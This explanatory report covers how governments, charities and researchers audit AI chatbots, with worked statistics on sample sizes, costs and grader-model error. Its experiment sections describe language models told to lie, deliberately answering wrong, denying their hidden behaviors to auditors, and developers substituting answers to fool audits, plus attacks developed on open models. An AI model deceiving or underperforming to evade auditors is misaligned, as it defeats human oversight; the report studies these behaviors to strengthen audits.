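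Officials also test models themselves. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that staff from the regulator's local offices were putting batches of questions to models from companies including ByteDance and Alibaba. Many of the questions concerned politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping. An employee of one AI company told the newspaper that its model had failed the first time for reasons that weren't very clear, and that the process took months.

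The standard is well designed in some respects. It sets minimum sample sizes, uses human markers, and counts excessive refusals separately from dangerous answers, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse everything. GAO's four trials didn't test for excessive refusals, so a service that refused every request would have passed. But under the standard, the company writes its own question banks, so they are not an independent data set. The officials' questions are independent, but outsiders can't check whether the officials marked the answers fairly.

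### Testing for obedience

The Chinese tests support the serious objection that a government may use its audits to measure whether a chatbot obeys it. Better sampling would not solve this problem. If officials asked 1,000 questions about a banned protest and counted every accurate answer as a failure, the margin of error would be small, but the test would still measure compliance with censorship.

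The objection also applies, in a weaker form, to democratic governments. Van der Burgt wants chatbots to refuse requests for voting advice, much as they refuse to help with weapons. A critic could fairly call that a state body asking companies to restrict political speech. But the authority's request doesn't favor one party, and no company needs its permission to release a chatbot. The benchmark was also open to checking, since voters, journalists and researchers can see how StemWijzer and Kieskompas work, and a party that thinks its views have been misrepresented can object in public.

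Part of the remedy is to separate what a chatbot did from whether it should have done it. Peters and colleagues asked a panel of three grader models only yes-or-no questions about each answer, such as whether it praised the party's position or expressed doubt, and applied their own standards afterwards. If a state auditor published its results this way, a reader who rejected the state's standard could apply another one to the same answers. For example, if a chatbot refused 40 of 100 requests to criticize a minister, officials might count the refusals as successes, and a press freedom group could count them as failures without repeating the test.

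Outsiders can also test for obedience directly by sending matched requests, as researchers did with résumés. They could ask a chatbot for the same satirical verse about 20 heads of government, ten of whom lead countries that punish such satire, and repeat each request ten times. If the chatbot refused 30 of 100 requests about those ten leaders and 5 of 100 about the others, the gap would be 25 percentage points. The margin of error would be about 10 points if the requests were independent, but wider in practice because the test covers only 20 leaders.

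Even a clear gap would not prove that a government had caused it. The company might be following a local law, or the model might have learned caution from text written under censorship. Testers could ask questions in several languages and from several countries, which would help separate these explanations. If the chatbot refused only users inside the country concerned, a local rule would be the most likely cause.

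Bland answers are weaker evidence than refusals. All three models that Peters and colleagues tested toned down the parties' language. GPT-5.4, from the American company OpenAI, did so the most, more than Qwen, from China's Alibaba. This shows that a chatbot may soften political language for reasons other than pressure from its own government. It doesn't show how Qwen handles Chinese politics, because the passages concerned German and Dutch parties.

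### What states can do that charities can't

The Dutch authority and GAO both worked with black-box access, so a charity could have sent the same requests, but it could not have done some of the related work. Its staff would have trouble explaining to the police why they had spent 12 hours asking a chatbot for dangerous information. They would also need experts to judge the answers and a secure place to keep them. GAO could use its own investigators, but working undercover did not exempt it from the services' safeguards, and account suspensions could interrupt a state's test as easily as a charity's.

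States can sometimes test products that the public can't yet use. Rozen and Godoy report in *Factbox-What we know about US stress tests of Google, xAI and Microsoft* that US government scientists examine unreleased models from several companies for risks. This lets a company fix a problem before it harms anyone. Tests are still needed after release, because the deployed system may differ from the model the scientists saw.

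National bodies also have the advantage of legal powers, although these often apply only within their own borders. A European data protection authority can demand information from companies and fine them for breaking privacy law. But biased voting advice does not necessarily break the laws the authority enforces. In February 2026 the Dutch authority rated progress on the legal framework and powers for supervising AI as insufficient. The Netherlands had missed deadlines for setting up supervision under the AI Act, and the European Commission had proposed delaying part of the law.

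EU law entitles users of very large platforms to a feed that doesn't rely on profiling. Meta offered one on Facebook and Instagram, but made it hard to find and kept switching users back. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, explains that neither it nor the Dutch consumer regulator could enforce the rule, because Meta has its European base in Ireland. That left enforcement to the Irish regulator and the European Commission. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, took Meta to court in the Netherlands and won. The judge gave Meta two weeks to change its platforms or face penalties of up to 5 million euros, though the company later obtained an extension until the end of 2025.

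In that case, a charity with the right to sue achieved more than a national regulator without jurisdiction. A regulator could also publish a careful test for a charity to use as evidence, or a charity's audit could prompt a regulator to demand a company's records. Some governments also require AI companies to hire their own auditors.

State auditors also have a guaranteed audience. GAO reports to Congress, which can hold hearings and change the law. The Dutch authority publishes a regular national review of AI, so it could repeat the voting test at each election and report what had changed. A charity, by contrast, has to find a new grant and persuade journalists to cover the results. But official reporting can be slow. GAO's results came out months after the tests, although the Dutch authority published its warning about a week before the election, when voters could still use it.

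### Keeping a state auditor independent

A national body's independence usually starts with legal protection for the people who run it. EU law forbids data protection authorities from taking instructions from anyone, and lets governments dismiss their members only for serious misconduct or because they no longer qualify for the post. The head of the US Government Accountability Office serves a single 15-year term, so a new president can't simply replace an unwelcome auditor. China's internet regulator is less independent of the country's leadership because it is also an office of the Communist Party.

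Politicians can still influence an auditor who is protected from dismissal. Members of Congress ask GAO to investigate particular subjects, so they can affect which risks it examines even if they have no say in the findings. GAO describes its work as nonpartisan, but the choice of subject can favor one side. If the office tested the same set of risks every year, a party in power could not easily get it to overlook an embarrassing one.

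The Dutch authority also depends on the government for money. It has asked the government to invest more in regulators' capacity, and the government could respond to an unwelcome audit by cutting the authority's budget. The authority has an interest of its own too, because it wants the strict rules of the AI Act to cover voting advice, which could give regulators like itself more to do. As with the broadcasters and the taxi drivers, it is therefore important that others can repeat the test.

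Tilburg University and the consultancy Berenschot evaluated how the Dutch authority functions, and a committee added its own advice. The authority presented the evaluation to parliament in March 2025, and the responsible minister replied in a public letter (Staatssecretaris van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2025). A similar review could check individual audits by having outside experts re-mark a random sample of the answers. If the experts disagreed with the authority about 30 of 200 answers, parliament would know to treat small differences between chatbots with caution.

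For political questions, the best protection is to let opposing sides supply the reference answers. Parties help compile the positions in StemWijzer and Wahl-O-Mat, so a government that wanted to misrepresent its opponents would have to alter statements they had helped write and could easily check. An auditor could do the same for disputed policies by asking each party to approve the summary of its own position before the test.

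GAO can't publish its full conversations without spreading dangerous information, so readers have to trust its judgment that the material would work. It could let a few outside specialists with security clearance read the conversations, and publish their votes on each result. It could also safely publish the number of attempts, the time each one took and the testers' qualifications.

A state auditor may be least reliable when testing the state's own systems. RisCanvi, the Catalan prisons' risk tool, went eleven years without an external audit, although the justice department could have ordered one at any time. Such neglect would be easier to notice if state auditors had to test government systems as often as private ones, ask the same questions, and publish the results in the same form.

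## An experiment on how much access, data and computing an audit needs

GAO, the Dutch data protection authority, Full Fact and the European broadcasters all judged chatbots by their answers alone. Their results can't show what these auditors would have gained from looking inside the models or from asking ten times as many questions. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tried to measure both gains. They simulated many thousands of audits in which they already knew the right result, varied the auditor's resources, and recorded how much better or worse the audit became.

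### How the experiment works

The researchers first choose a property to measure, such as bias, and a score for how well an auditor measures it. They then train a small neural network, called a probe, to act as the auditor. The probe receives whatever an auditor could obtain from the model under test and estimates the property. It learns from examples with known answers, and the researchers score it on examples it has not seen. They repeat this for every combination of access, data and computing.

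One resource is access to the model. A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. At the lowest level of access, the probe receives only the model's final output. The next level adds the model's confidence scores, and further levels add the hidden layers one at a time, starting with the one nearest the output.

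Data here means the number of queries or transcripts the auditor has. Compute means the size of the probe, counted in parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), not the price of sending questions to a model. The probes had at most about 200,000 parameters, whereas the language models in the experiment had 24 to 72 billion. Fitting a lie-detection probe at one level of access took an average of 23 seconds on a single graphics card. Goyal and colleagues' finding that compute helps therefore doesn't imply that a charity needs a data center.

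Finally, the researchers draw lines through the combinations that give equally good audits, like contour lines on a map. Suppose 200 queries without internal access give the same error as 50 queries with access to one hidden layer. A company that refused to open its model could then offer the auditor four times as many queries. If no number of queries without internal access could match that error, extra queries would be a poor substitute for access.

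Only researchers who have full access and know the right answers can run such an experiment, so it can help plan audits but can't replace them. Its scores are also a minimum for what a probe can achieve with the same resources, since a better-designed one might score higher.

### Measuring bias takes more queries

The property in the first task was the fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups:

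Fairness gap = |average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B|

If a lender's model approves 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the averages are 0.60 and 0.45 and the gap is 0.15. New York's impact ratio is the lower average divided by the higher, or 0.75.

Goyal and colleagues scored the probe by its mean absolute error, the average distance between its estimates and the true values. If two models have gaps of 0.15 and 0.30 and the probe estimates 0.20 and 0.27, it is off by 0.05 and 0.03, so its mean absolute error is 0.04.

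The experiment used 1,650 small classifiers, models that answer yes or no, trained on invented data. To produce a wide range of gaps between the two groups, the training rewarded some classifiers for treating the groups differently and penalized others for it. For each estimate, the probe had 4 to 100 queries, half from each group.

With probes of 10,000 parameters or more, extra queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10, while internal access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. A reduction of 0.10 is large when the gap might be 0.15. These figures come from the best of 64 runs for each combination of resources, and a real auditor would not know which run was best.

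The result makes sense because the fairness gap depends only on outputs. An auditor who sees enough outputs can estimate the gap from them, and seeing the hidden layers adds little. If a model gives a positive output for about half of each group, 50 queries per group leave a margin of error of about 20 percentage points on the gap, and 1,000 per group reduce it to about 4. Auditors can do somewhat better by choosing their queries more cleverly.

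Larger probes also cut the error by 0.02 to 0.10, but probe size probably matters less to real auditors. The probe had to learn from examples how to compare two averages, whereas a person can subtract one from the other. A tenants' charity that sent matched applications to a screening tool would need many applications, but could compare the results in a spreadsheet.

Access to the hidden layers would not have helped the auditors working under New York's hiring law either, because they lacked data on applicants' race and sex.

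### Detecting substituted answers takes internal access

In the second task, the developer sometimes cheated. Suppose an auditor asks how a lender's model treats a particular applicant. The model rejects her, but the lender reports the model's approval of a similar applicant instead. The probe had to distinguish honest reports from substituted ones.

Goyal and colleagues used 1,500 small classifiers and made the cheating hard to spot. For each query, they looked for a similar input that got the opposite answer with about the same confidence, and presented the model's response to that input as its response to the query.

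They scored the probe by AUROC, which Dribia called AUC and used for the Catalan prison tool. Here it measures how often the probe rates a substituted response as more suspicious than an honest one. Guessing at random would score 0.5.

With only the model's yes-or-no predictions, the probe scored about 0.50 regardless of its size or the number of queries, because a "yes" for one applicant looks the same as a "yes" for another. Access to the model's confidence raised the score by 0.08 on average, and access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, perhaps because it retains details of the applicant that later layers discard. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, and larger probes rarely helped.

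These gains bring the average score to only about 0.69, so internal access made detection possible but far from reliable, though the average includes probes trained on a single query per model, which did little better than guessing.

How much access an auditor needs also depends on how carefully the company cheats. In a variation, Goyal and colleagues replaced the model's response with its response to the most similar input that had received the opposite answer, without matching the original's confidence. The probe could then detect the cheating almost perfectly from the confidence figure alone, because the model was unsure about these borderline inputs.

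This task exposes an assumption in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, which Cen also co-wrote. The paper lists as an advantage of black-box tests that their results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice, whereas human recruiters can misreport their preferences in interviews. The guarantee holds only if the queries reach the real system and the answers come back unaltered. The broadcasters had good reason to believe this because they typed their questions into the public versions of the chatbots. An auditor who gives a company a file of test cases and receives a file of results has much less reason to believe it. Auditors can also guard against substitution in other ways, such as posing as ordinary customers.

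The classifiers in these two tasks each took five inputs and had fewer than 900 parameters, so the largest fairness probe was over 200 times the size of the model it audited. No auditor of a commercial chatbot could have that advantage. The reasons behind the results seem likely to hold for larger models, but the exact numbers may not.

### Lie detection in language models

The third task used four openly available language models: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B (the numbers are billions of parameters). The transcripts came from Liars' Bench, a public collection of honest and dishonest replies. In these transcripts, a user asks whether a simple statement is true, and the model has hidden instructions either to answer truthfully or to deceive. When told to deceive, for example, Llama denied that Bishkek was a city and described it as a traditional Kyrgyz dish. A reply counts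 as a lie only if the model was told to deceive and wrongly answered a question that it otherwise answers correctly. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instructions.

The table gives the average AUROC for the largest probe. "Word probabilities" summarize the probabilities the model assigned to each piece of its reply, and "one hidden layer" also includes everything from the lower levels of access.

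| Model | 3,000 transcripts, reply text only | 3,000 transcripts, with word probabilities | 100 transcripts, with one hidden layer | 3,000 transcripts, with one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.798 | 0.883 | 0.849 | 0.961 |
| Gemma | 0.925 | 0.932 | 0.930 | 0.984 |
| Llama | 0.877 | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.984 |
| Qwen | 0.855 | 0.884 | 0.983 | 0.996 |
| Average | 0.863 | 0.904 | 0.924 | 0.981 |

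On average, audits with 100 transcripts and access to one hidden layer scored slightly higher (0.92) than audits with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layer (0.90). Audits with both 3,000 transcripts and the hidden layer scored highest (0.98). Almost all the benefit of giving the probe access to hidden layers came from the first one. Each deeper layer added 0.01 or less, so a company could give auditors most of what they need for this task without giving them access to the whole model.

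The 0.90 figure includes word probabilities, which users of a chatbot app don't see. The average with the reply text alone was 0.86, which is the fairer figure for an outside spot check.

The averages also hide large differences between models. For Qwen, 100 transcripts with a hidden layer far outperformed 3,000 without one. For Gemma, the two performed equally well, and for Mistral the 3,000 transcripts did better. Qwen's results alone would suggest that internal access is indispensable, while Gemma's would suggest that 30 times as many transcripts could replace it.

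Probe size made little difference. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger raised the average score by at most 0.035. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method with no hidden layers, did about as well as the best probes.

A detector with an AUROC of 0.98 can get more than 2 percent of its verdicts wrong, because AUROC is not the share of verdicts that are correct. If the scores for lies and honest replies follow bell curves of the same width, the detector can catch 93 percent of lies while wrongly flagging 7 percent of honest replies. Roughly half of the replies in the experiment were lies. If only 100 of 10,000 replies were lies, the detector would flag 93 lies and 693 honest replies, so about seven in eight accusations would be false.

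Goyal and colleagues found a greater weakness when they tested the probes on three unfamiliar kinds of lie. In the first, the model falsely denies knowing the answer to a technical question after the user states a harmful purpose. In the second, it deliberately answers a multiple-choice question wrong. In the third, it misdescribes its own character. With the most data and full access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind of lie to 0.67 on the new ones.

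The multiple-choice lies were the hardest to detect. On Llama and Mistral, probes with full access scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing. Llama's probes scored higher, at 0.57, when given the word probabilities without any hidden layers. Training on more transcripts also slightly lowered the average score on new kinds of lie for probes with access to hidden layers.

The probes may have learned to recognize traces of an order to deceive rather than lying itself. Every lie they trained on followed such an order, and traces of it may remain in the hidden layers even though the probes never receive the order itself. Probes that rely on these traces would fail on a model that lies for another reason. An auditor with internal access therefore also needs varied examples of dishonesty. These are hard to collect because a false reply may be an honest mistake, so somebody has to establish what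 the model answers under neutral conditions before labeling the reply a lie.

Most spot checks avoid this difficulty because the auditor has a reference answer. When a chatbot said that Arizona voters had five business days to fix a signature, ISD could mark the answer wrong by checking the official deadline, without knowing whether the chatbot "believed" it.

### The argument that outputs are not enough

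Two years before this experiment, Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need far more than a model's answers. They called for white-box access to the model's internal workings and "outside-the-box" access to training data, source code, documentation and the company's own test results.

Their central point is that a finite number of queries can't guarantee that a system is safe. Queries can prove that a failure exists, but an auditor who finds none may have asked the wrong questions. Even if a chatbot answers 3,000 randomly sampled questions without a dangerous error, its true error rate could still be as high as 0.1 percent, or 1,000 errors in every million such questions. A random sample is almost useless for finding a flaw that appears only after an unusual phrase.

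With internal access, an auditor can calculate how a small change to the input would affect the output, and use those calculations to search for failures instead of guessing. Casper and colleagues note that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from this method. Researchers developed the attacks on open models, whose internals anyone can inspect, and then used them on the closed ones. The example also supports audits by outsiders without internal access, because a charity with technical help could do the same.

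Auditors who can train a model further can also look for dormant abilities. Developers try to suppress harmful knowledge, but training on a small number of new examples can bring it back. GAO's investigators got dangerous information from chatbots through conversation alone. If they had failed, they would not have known whether the knowledge was absent or only suppressed.

Casper and colleagues' example of what access to a model's internals adds is less convincing. An auditor without that access who suspects a chatbot of pandering to users' politics can only collect answers and look for pandering. With access, the auditor could also check whether the values the model computes internally reveal if the user is conservative or liberal. If they don't, the model probably can't adjust its answers to suit. But a capable chatbot's internal values will usually reflect what a user has just told it,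 and that doesn't prove that it panders. An outsider could test the behavior more directly by asking the same 200 questions twice, once as a conservative and once as a liberal, and comparing the answers.

There is a strong case for giving auditors access to documents, because some questions concern the company's conduct. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* cites Facebook, whose news feed formula in about 2017 gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". Facebook's own data scientists later found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. The public learned of this only in 2021, from a whistleblower. Outsiders could have measured how much angry material the feed showed, but an auditor who could read the formula might have questioned the weighting years earlier.

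However, documents can't replace tests, because the same training data can produce a model that discriminates or one that doesn't, depending on how the developer uses it. In *Auditing AI*, Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues compare a black-box test to crashing a car, and full access to crashing it and inspecting every part. They consider black-box access more than enough in many cases, but accept that someone contesting a decision may need to know how the developer's choices led to it.

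### Whether auditors can use what they see inside

Casper and colleagues showed that internal access lets auditors use more methods. Later experiments tested whether those methods help an auditor find a hidden problem, with mixed results.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to have hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and to deny them when asked. An AI agent then investigated each model with different tools and made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. When the agent used ordinary conversation, one of the guesses was right in 35.5 percent of investigations. The best tool, which had a second AI model write many varied openings for the tested model to continue, raised this to 58.0 percent without examining the model's internals. Tools that read or altered the internals did worse than the best tools that did not,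 and one of them lowered the success rate to 22.3 percent.

This is evidence against the view that inside access is always better, but it supports spot checks less strongly, because the best-performing tool makes the model continue raw text without the usual chat format, which chatbot apps don't allow. The 35.5 percent is closer to what a member of the public could achieve. The tool's gains also largely disappeared on the models that had learned from demonstrations and been trained hardest against confessing. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, and AI companies stand to benefit from a finding that auditors don't need access to a model's internals. But the team released its models and tools, so critics can repeat the test.

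Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) found in *Pando* that access to a model's internals can help an auditor when the model doesn't truthfully explain its decisions. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by a secret rule. Some models explained the rule truthfully, some gave no explanation, and some confidently described a false rule. An AI auditor saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others. When the explanations were truthful, asking the model worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they were missing or false, tools that trace which inputs drove a decision improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Several other well-known methods of reading a model's internals gave no reliable benefit.

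The type of problem matters too. *How to train your model organism* (2026) tested auditors on clinical models with planted biases. All three internal tools helped auditors find a bias about race, but one of them made auditors worse at finding a bias about age.

Researchers planted the flaws in each of these experiments. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that it is unclear whether a tool that finds implanted behaviors will also find ones that arise naturally. Casper and colleagues call white-box access necessary but not sufficient for rigor. The later evidence supports the claim that it is not sufficient more strongly than the claim that it is necessary, at least for audits that measure ordinary behavior.

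### Which questions an outside spot check can answer

Outside auditors with reliable reference answers can measure how often a deployed system gives wrong answers to a defined set of questions. They can also compare results across groups, languages or dates if they can ask enough questions. For these purposes, the results of Goyal and colleagues' first task suggest that spending money on more queries will usually help more than campaigning for internal access.

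Outputs can give some evidence about causes, as Peters and colleagues showed by changing the information about political parties that they gave to models. For many chatbot errors, hidden layers might not be the best place to look. If a chatbot gives last year's registration deadline because its search tool found an old page, an auditor would find the cause faster in a record of the search than in the model's internal values. Goyal and colleagues did not test access to such records, though they suggest it as an extension. Their language models also ran without the search tools and filters of a commercial product.

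An outside spot check can't show that a rare failure never happens, rule out a behavior whose trigger nobody thought to try, or establish what a company knew or intended. It is also a poor way to tell a lie from a mistake when the auditor doesn't know the truth, although the 0.67 result on unfamiliar lies suggests that auditors with internal access can't yet do this reliably either.

Goyal and colleagues recommend that auditing rules specify access, data and compute together for each purpose. A regulator that wants to know whether a lender's model favors men should first ask for more queries and better records of applicants' sex. If the regulator suspects the lender of reporting false answers, it should ask to see the model's internal values, or send its queries in a way the lender can't recognize.

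## What an audit costs, and what cheaper computing changed

Extra queries help an auditor only if somebody can pay for them and mark the answers. Suppose the tenants' charity wants to test five chatbots on eviction law, in English and Spanish. It wants to know how often each chatbot is wrong, whether Spanish speakers get worse answers, and whether any chatbot occasionally gives advice that could cause a tenant to lose their home.

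### How many answers the charity needs

To measure one chatbot's error rate, the charity needs a random sample of questions. The size of the sample depends on the margin of error it will accept:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / E²

Here p is the error rate the charity expects, E is the margin of error, and 1.96 is the value that gives 95 percent confidence. To measure an error rate of 10 percent to within 2 points, the charity needs 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0004, or about 865 answers. A margin of 1 point would take four times as many.

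The margin of error matters only if the charity wants to draw conclusions about eviction questions in general. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar ones, as ExecutiveGov explains. A chatbot that gets 20 of 200 questions wrong has an error rate of exactly 10 percent on those 200, but its error rate on all the questions tenants might ask could be anywhere from about 6 to 14 percent.

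Comparing two languages takes more answers, because chance affects both rates:

n in each language = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 0.84 gives the test 80 percent power, which is its chance of detecting a difference of that size if it exists. The charity needs about 1,030 answers in each language to distinguish a 10 percent error rate in English from a 14 percent error rate in Spanish.

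That formula assumes unrelated questions in the two languages. If the charity translates its questions, it can compare the answers pair by pair, so differences in difficulty between questions no longer matter. The sample size then depends on how often a chatbot gets a question right in only one of the languages. If that happens on 12 percent of questions, about 580 questions are enough. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives a similar example for two models, in which about 969 shared questions can detect a 3-point gap. With separate questions for each model, and error rates of 10 and 13 percent, each model would need about 1,770 questions. The charity can't know in advance how often results will differ between the languages, so it should plan for 1,030 questions. Asking five chatbots each question in both languages produces 10,300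 answers.

Five chatbots also make ten pairs. If all five were equally accurate and the charity tested every pair at the usual 5 percent level, it would find at least one false difference more than a quarter of the time. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, corrects for this by setting a stricter standard when there are more comparisons. It also calculates sample sizes.

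Rare failures need a different formula. If a failure occurs in a share p of answers, the chance of seeing it at least once in n answers is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a failure that occurs once in 1,000 answers, the charity needs about 3,000 answers to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it. The number needed is roughly 3 divided by the failure rate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives 299 answers for a failure rate of 1 in 100 and almost 30,000 for 1 in 10,000. The charity's 2,060 answers from each chatbot would give it an 87 percent chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000 failure but only a 19 percent chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 one. Many professional safety tests are no better at detecting rare failures, and the largest of the eight test sets Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts.

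These numbers apply to questions that the auditor fixed in advance. Kaur points out that an expert who sends a hundred requests, adapting each to the last reply, has run only one trial. GAO would therefore need more testers, not just more requests, to estimate a failure rate.

### Why repeats of one question are not independent

The formulas also assume that the answers are independent. Suppose the charity saves effort by writing 87 questions and asking each ten times. That gives it 870 answers, slightly more than the 865 it needs. But a chatbot that has the wrong notice period for an eviction will probably get that question wrong all ten times. The nine repeats show how consistent the chatbot is, but add little information about how it would do on other questions.

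Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of answers per question, and ρ measures how similar those answers are. ρ is 0 if answers to the same question are no more alike than answers to different questions, and 1 if they are always identical. Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent answers.

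*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect with school math problems built from templates, in which the names and numbers change but the structure doesn't. Across repeated draws of 100 problems, one small model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. The correlation between problems from the same template was about 0.74. If the charity's repeats were as strongly correlated, the design effect would be 7.7, its 870 answers would give as much information as about 114 independent ones, and its margin of error would be 5.5 points instead of 2.

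The correlation for eviction questions could be quite different. Qiu found a correlation of only about 0.04 between programming tasks from the same software project, and questions about one housing statute might fall somewhere between the two values. The correlation matters because a housing lawyer may struggle to write 1,030 questions that don't depend on the same few dozen rules.

The charity can estimate the correlation from a small pilot or from last year's audit. Qiu used the published results of ten programming systems to predict how much other systems' scores would vary. The prediction was usually within 3 percent for a typical system, but individual systems differed more, so the charity should recalculate once it has its own results.

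*KinyaMed* (2026) describes an extreme example, a medical test set in Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda. Its 17,942 rows are all rearrangements of nine sentences. A margin of error calculated from the rows would be tiny, but it would only show how the score might change with more rearrangements of those sentences.

The usual remedy, which *GYROval* (2026) recommends for tests of language models, is to average the repeats of each question and treat the question as one observation. A similar correction exists for groups of related questions, but it works poorly with few groups, and *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50. With Qiu's ten templates, a correction of this kind produced 95 percent intervals that contained the true score only 85 percent of the time. The charity should therefore ask most questions once and repeat only a small subset to measure consistency.

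### What it costs to collect and mark the answers

Querying a model costs little. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. According to the website Live in the Future, OpenAI charged $14 per million output tokens for GPT-5.2 in early 2026 and $0.40 for the much smaller GPT-5 nano. At 1,000 tokens per answer, the charity's 10,300 answers would cost about $144 with GPT-5.2 and $4 with GPT-5 nano. OpenAI has since released newer models, so these prices are only a rough guide. A model that reasons at length might use ten times as many tokens, and web searches may cost extra, but the total would probably still be less than a few thousand dollars.

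Marking is a much larger job. At two minutes per answer, the charity would need 343 hours to mark everything by hand. Two minutes is realistic only if the marker already has a reference answer, since some of the European broadcasters' journalists spent hours on a single reply. At two minutes each, one person working full-time would need 5,000 hours, or nearly three years, to mark 150,000 answers, about as many as IFPG collected before the US midterms. Full Fact could mark its answers by hand because it used only 22 questions.

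A grader model can do most of this work, and the price of using one has fallen sharply. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), an article from the research group Epoch AI, estimates the lowest cost of reaching a given score on several tests. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, cost an average of 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model reached the same score for 0.04 cents per question.

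If grading an answer takes about as much computing as answering an exam question, the charity's 10,300 answers would have cost about $3,100 to grade in January 2025 and about $4 by mid-2026. The cost of grading 150,000 answers would have fallen from $45,000 to $60. Most charities could not have run an audit on that scale when it required either the 5,000 hours or the $45,000.

These figures give the price of a fixed level of ability. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), the full report behind the article, puts the average fall at about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year, across five tests of math, science and games. The price of a given level falls by 66 percent a quarter at first, slowing to 32 percent two years later. Grading benefits fully from this trend because, once a model can reliably compare an eviction answer with a reference answer, the charity doesn't need a smarter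 one and can switch to whichever model does the same job for less.

Querying benefits less, because the charity has to test the products that tenants use now and pay whatever their makers charge. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, tracked the posted prices of more than 3,000 models. Between January 2025 and July 2026, individual models' prices per token fell by only about 7 percent a year. Buyers got more for their money mainly because companies released better models at similar prices. Zhu estimated that prices adjusted for ability fell by about 40 percent a year, but found no clear fall in the first seven months of 2026.

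That is far slower than Roodman and Bye's 13-fold, partly because the two estimates measure different things. Roodman and Bye followed the cheapest way to reach a fixed score, which includes any savings from models needing fewer tokens. Zhu estimated prices per token across the whole market. Zhu also tried to calculate the price per completed task but could not establish a decline, though the data covered too few models to refute Epoch's estimate. The charity should therefore assume that next year's queries will cost about as much as this year's. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, but that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply.

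### Correcting a grader model's mistakes

Cheap grading is useful only if the auditor knows how often the grader is wrong. A grader can reject a correct answer or accept an incorrect one, and these errors rarely cancel out. Suppose a chatbot is right 90 percent of the time, and the grader accepts 95 percent of correct answers and rejects 80 percent of incorrect ones. The grader will accept 87.5 percent of all answers (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.20), so the charity would report an error rate of 12.5 percent when the true rate is 10 percent. Grading more answers would shrink the margin of error around the charity's figure but would not correct this bias.

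Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for this with a formula that epidemiologists developed for imperfect medical tests:

true accuracy = (share accepted + r − 1) / (r + a − 1)

Here a is the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, and r is the share of incorrect answers that it rejects. In the example, the formula gives (0.875 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.90, which is the true figure. To estimate a and r, people mark a sample of answers that the grader has also marked.

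*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compared methods with and without the correction, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as graders. When a grader was substantially biased, the uncorrected 90 percent intervals never contained the true value, while the corrected ones contained it about 90 percent of the time.

But the human-marked sample has to be large. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, with a grader that accepts 90 percent of correct answers and rejects 70 percent of incorrect ones, it takes about 200 marked answers to get an interval less than 10 points wide. With that many, an auditor could also skip the grader and calculate the error rate directly from the marked answers. When Lee and colleagues tested seven graders on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies, human marks alone gave more precise estimates than any of the graders with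 correction. On AlpacaEval, another set of comparisons, a GPT-4.1-mini grader with correction gave a more precise estimate than human marks alone.

Lee and colleagues' formulas also imply that the charity's grader must be right at least 93 percent of the time, if 10 percent of answers are wrong and the grader is equally accurate on correct and incorrect answers. Otherwise, the charity would get a more precise error rate from the human marks alone, even if the grader could mark an unlimited number of answers. A grader may be able to meet that standard, since checking an answer against a lawyer's reference answer is usually easier than predicting which of two replies people will prefer. ISD's grader model came close to or exceeded it on the leading questions in its election audit.

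The comparison between languages is less reliable. Suppose a chatbot is wrong 10 percent of the time in both languages, but the grader accepts only 90 percent of correct answers in Spanish, compared with 95 percent in English. The raw error rates would be 17 percent in Spanish and 12.5 percent in English. The grader alone would create this gap of 4.5 points, which is larger than the one the charity designed its audit to detect. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives a similar warning about using one human-marked sample to correct the scores of several models. The charity should draw its human-marked sample from every chatbot in both languages.

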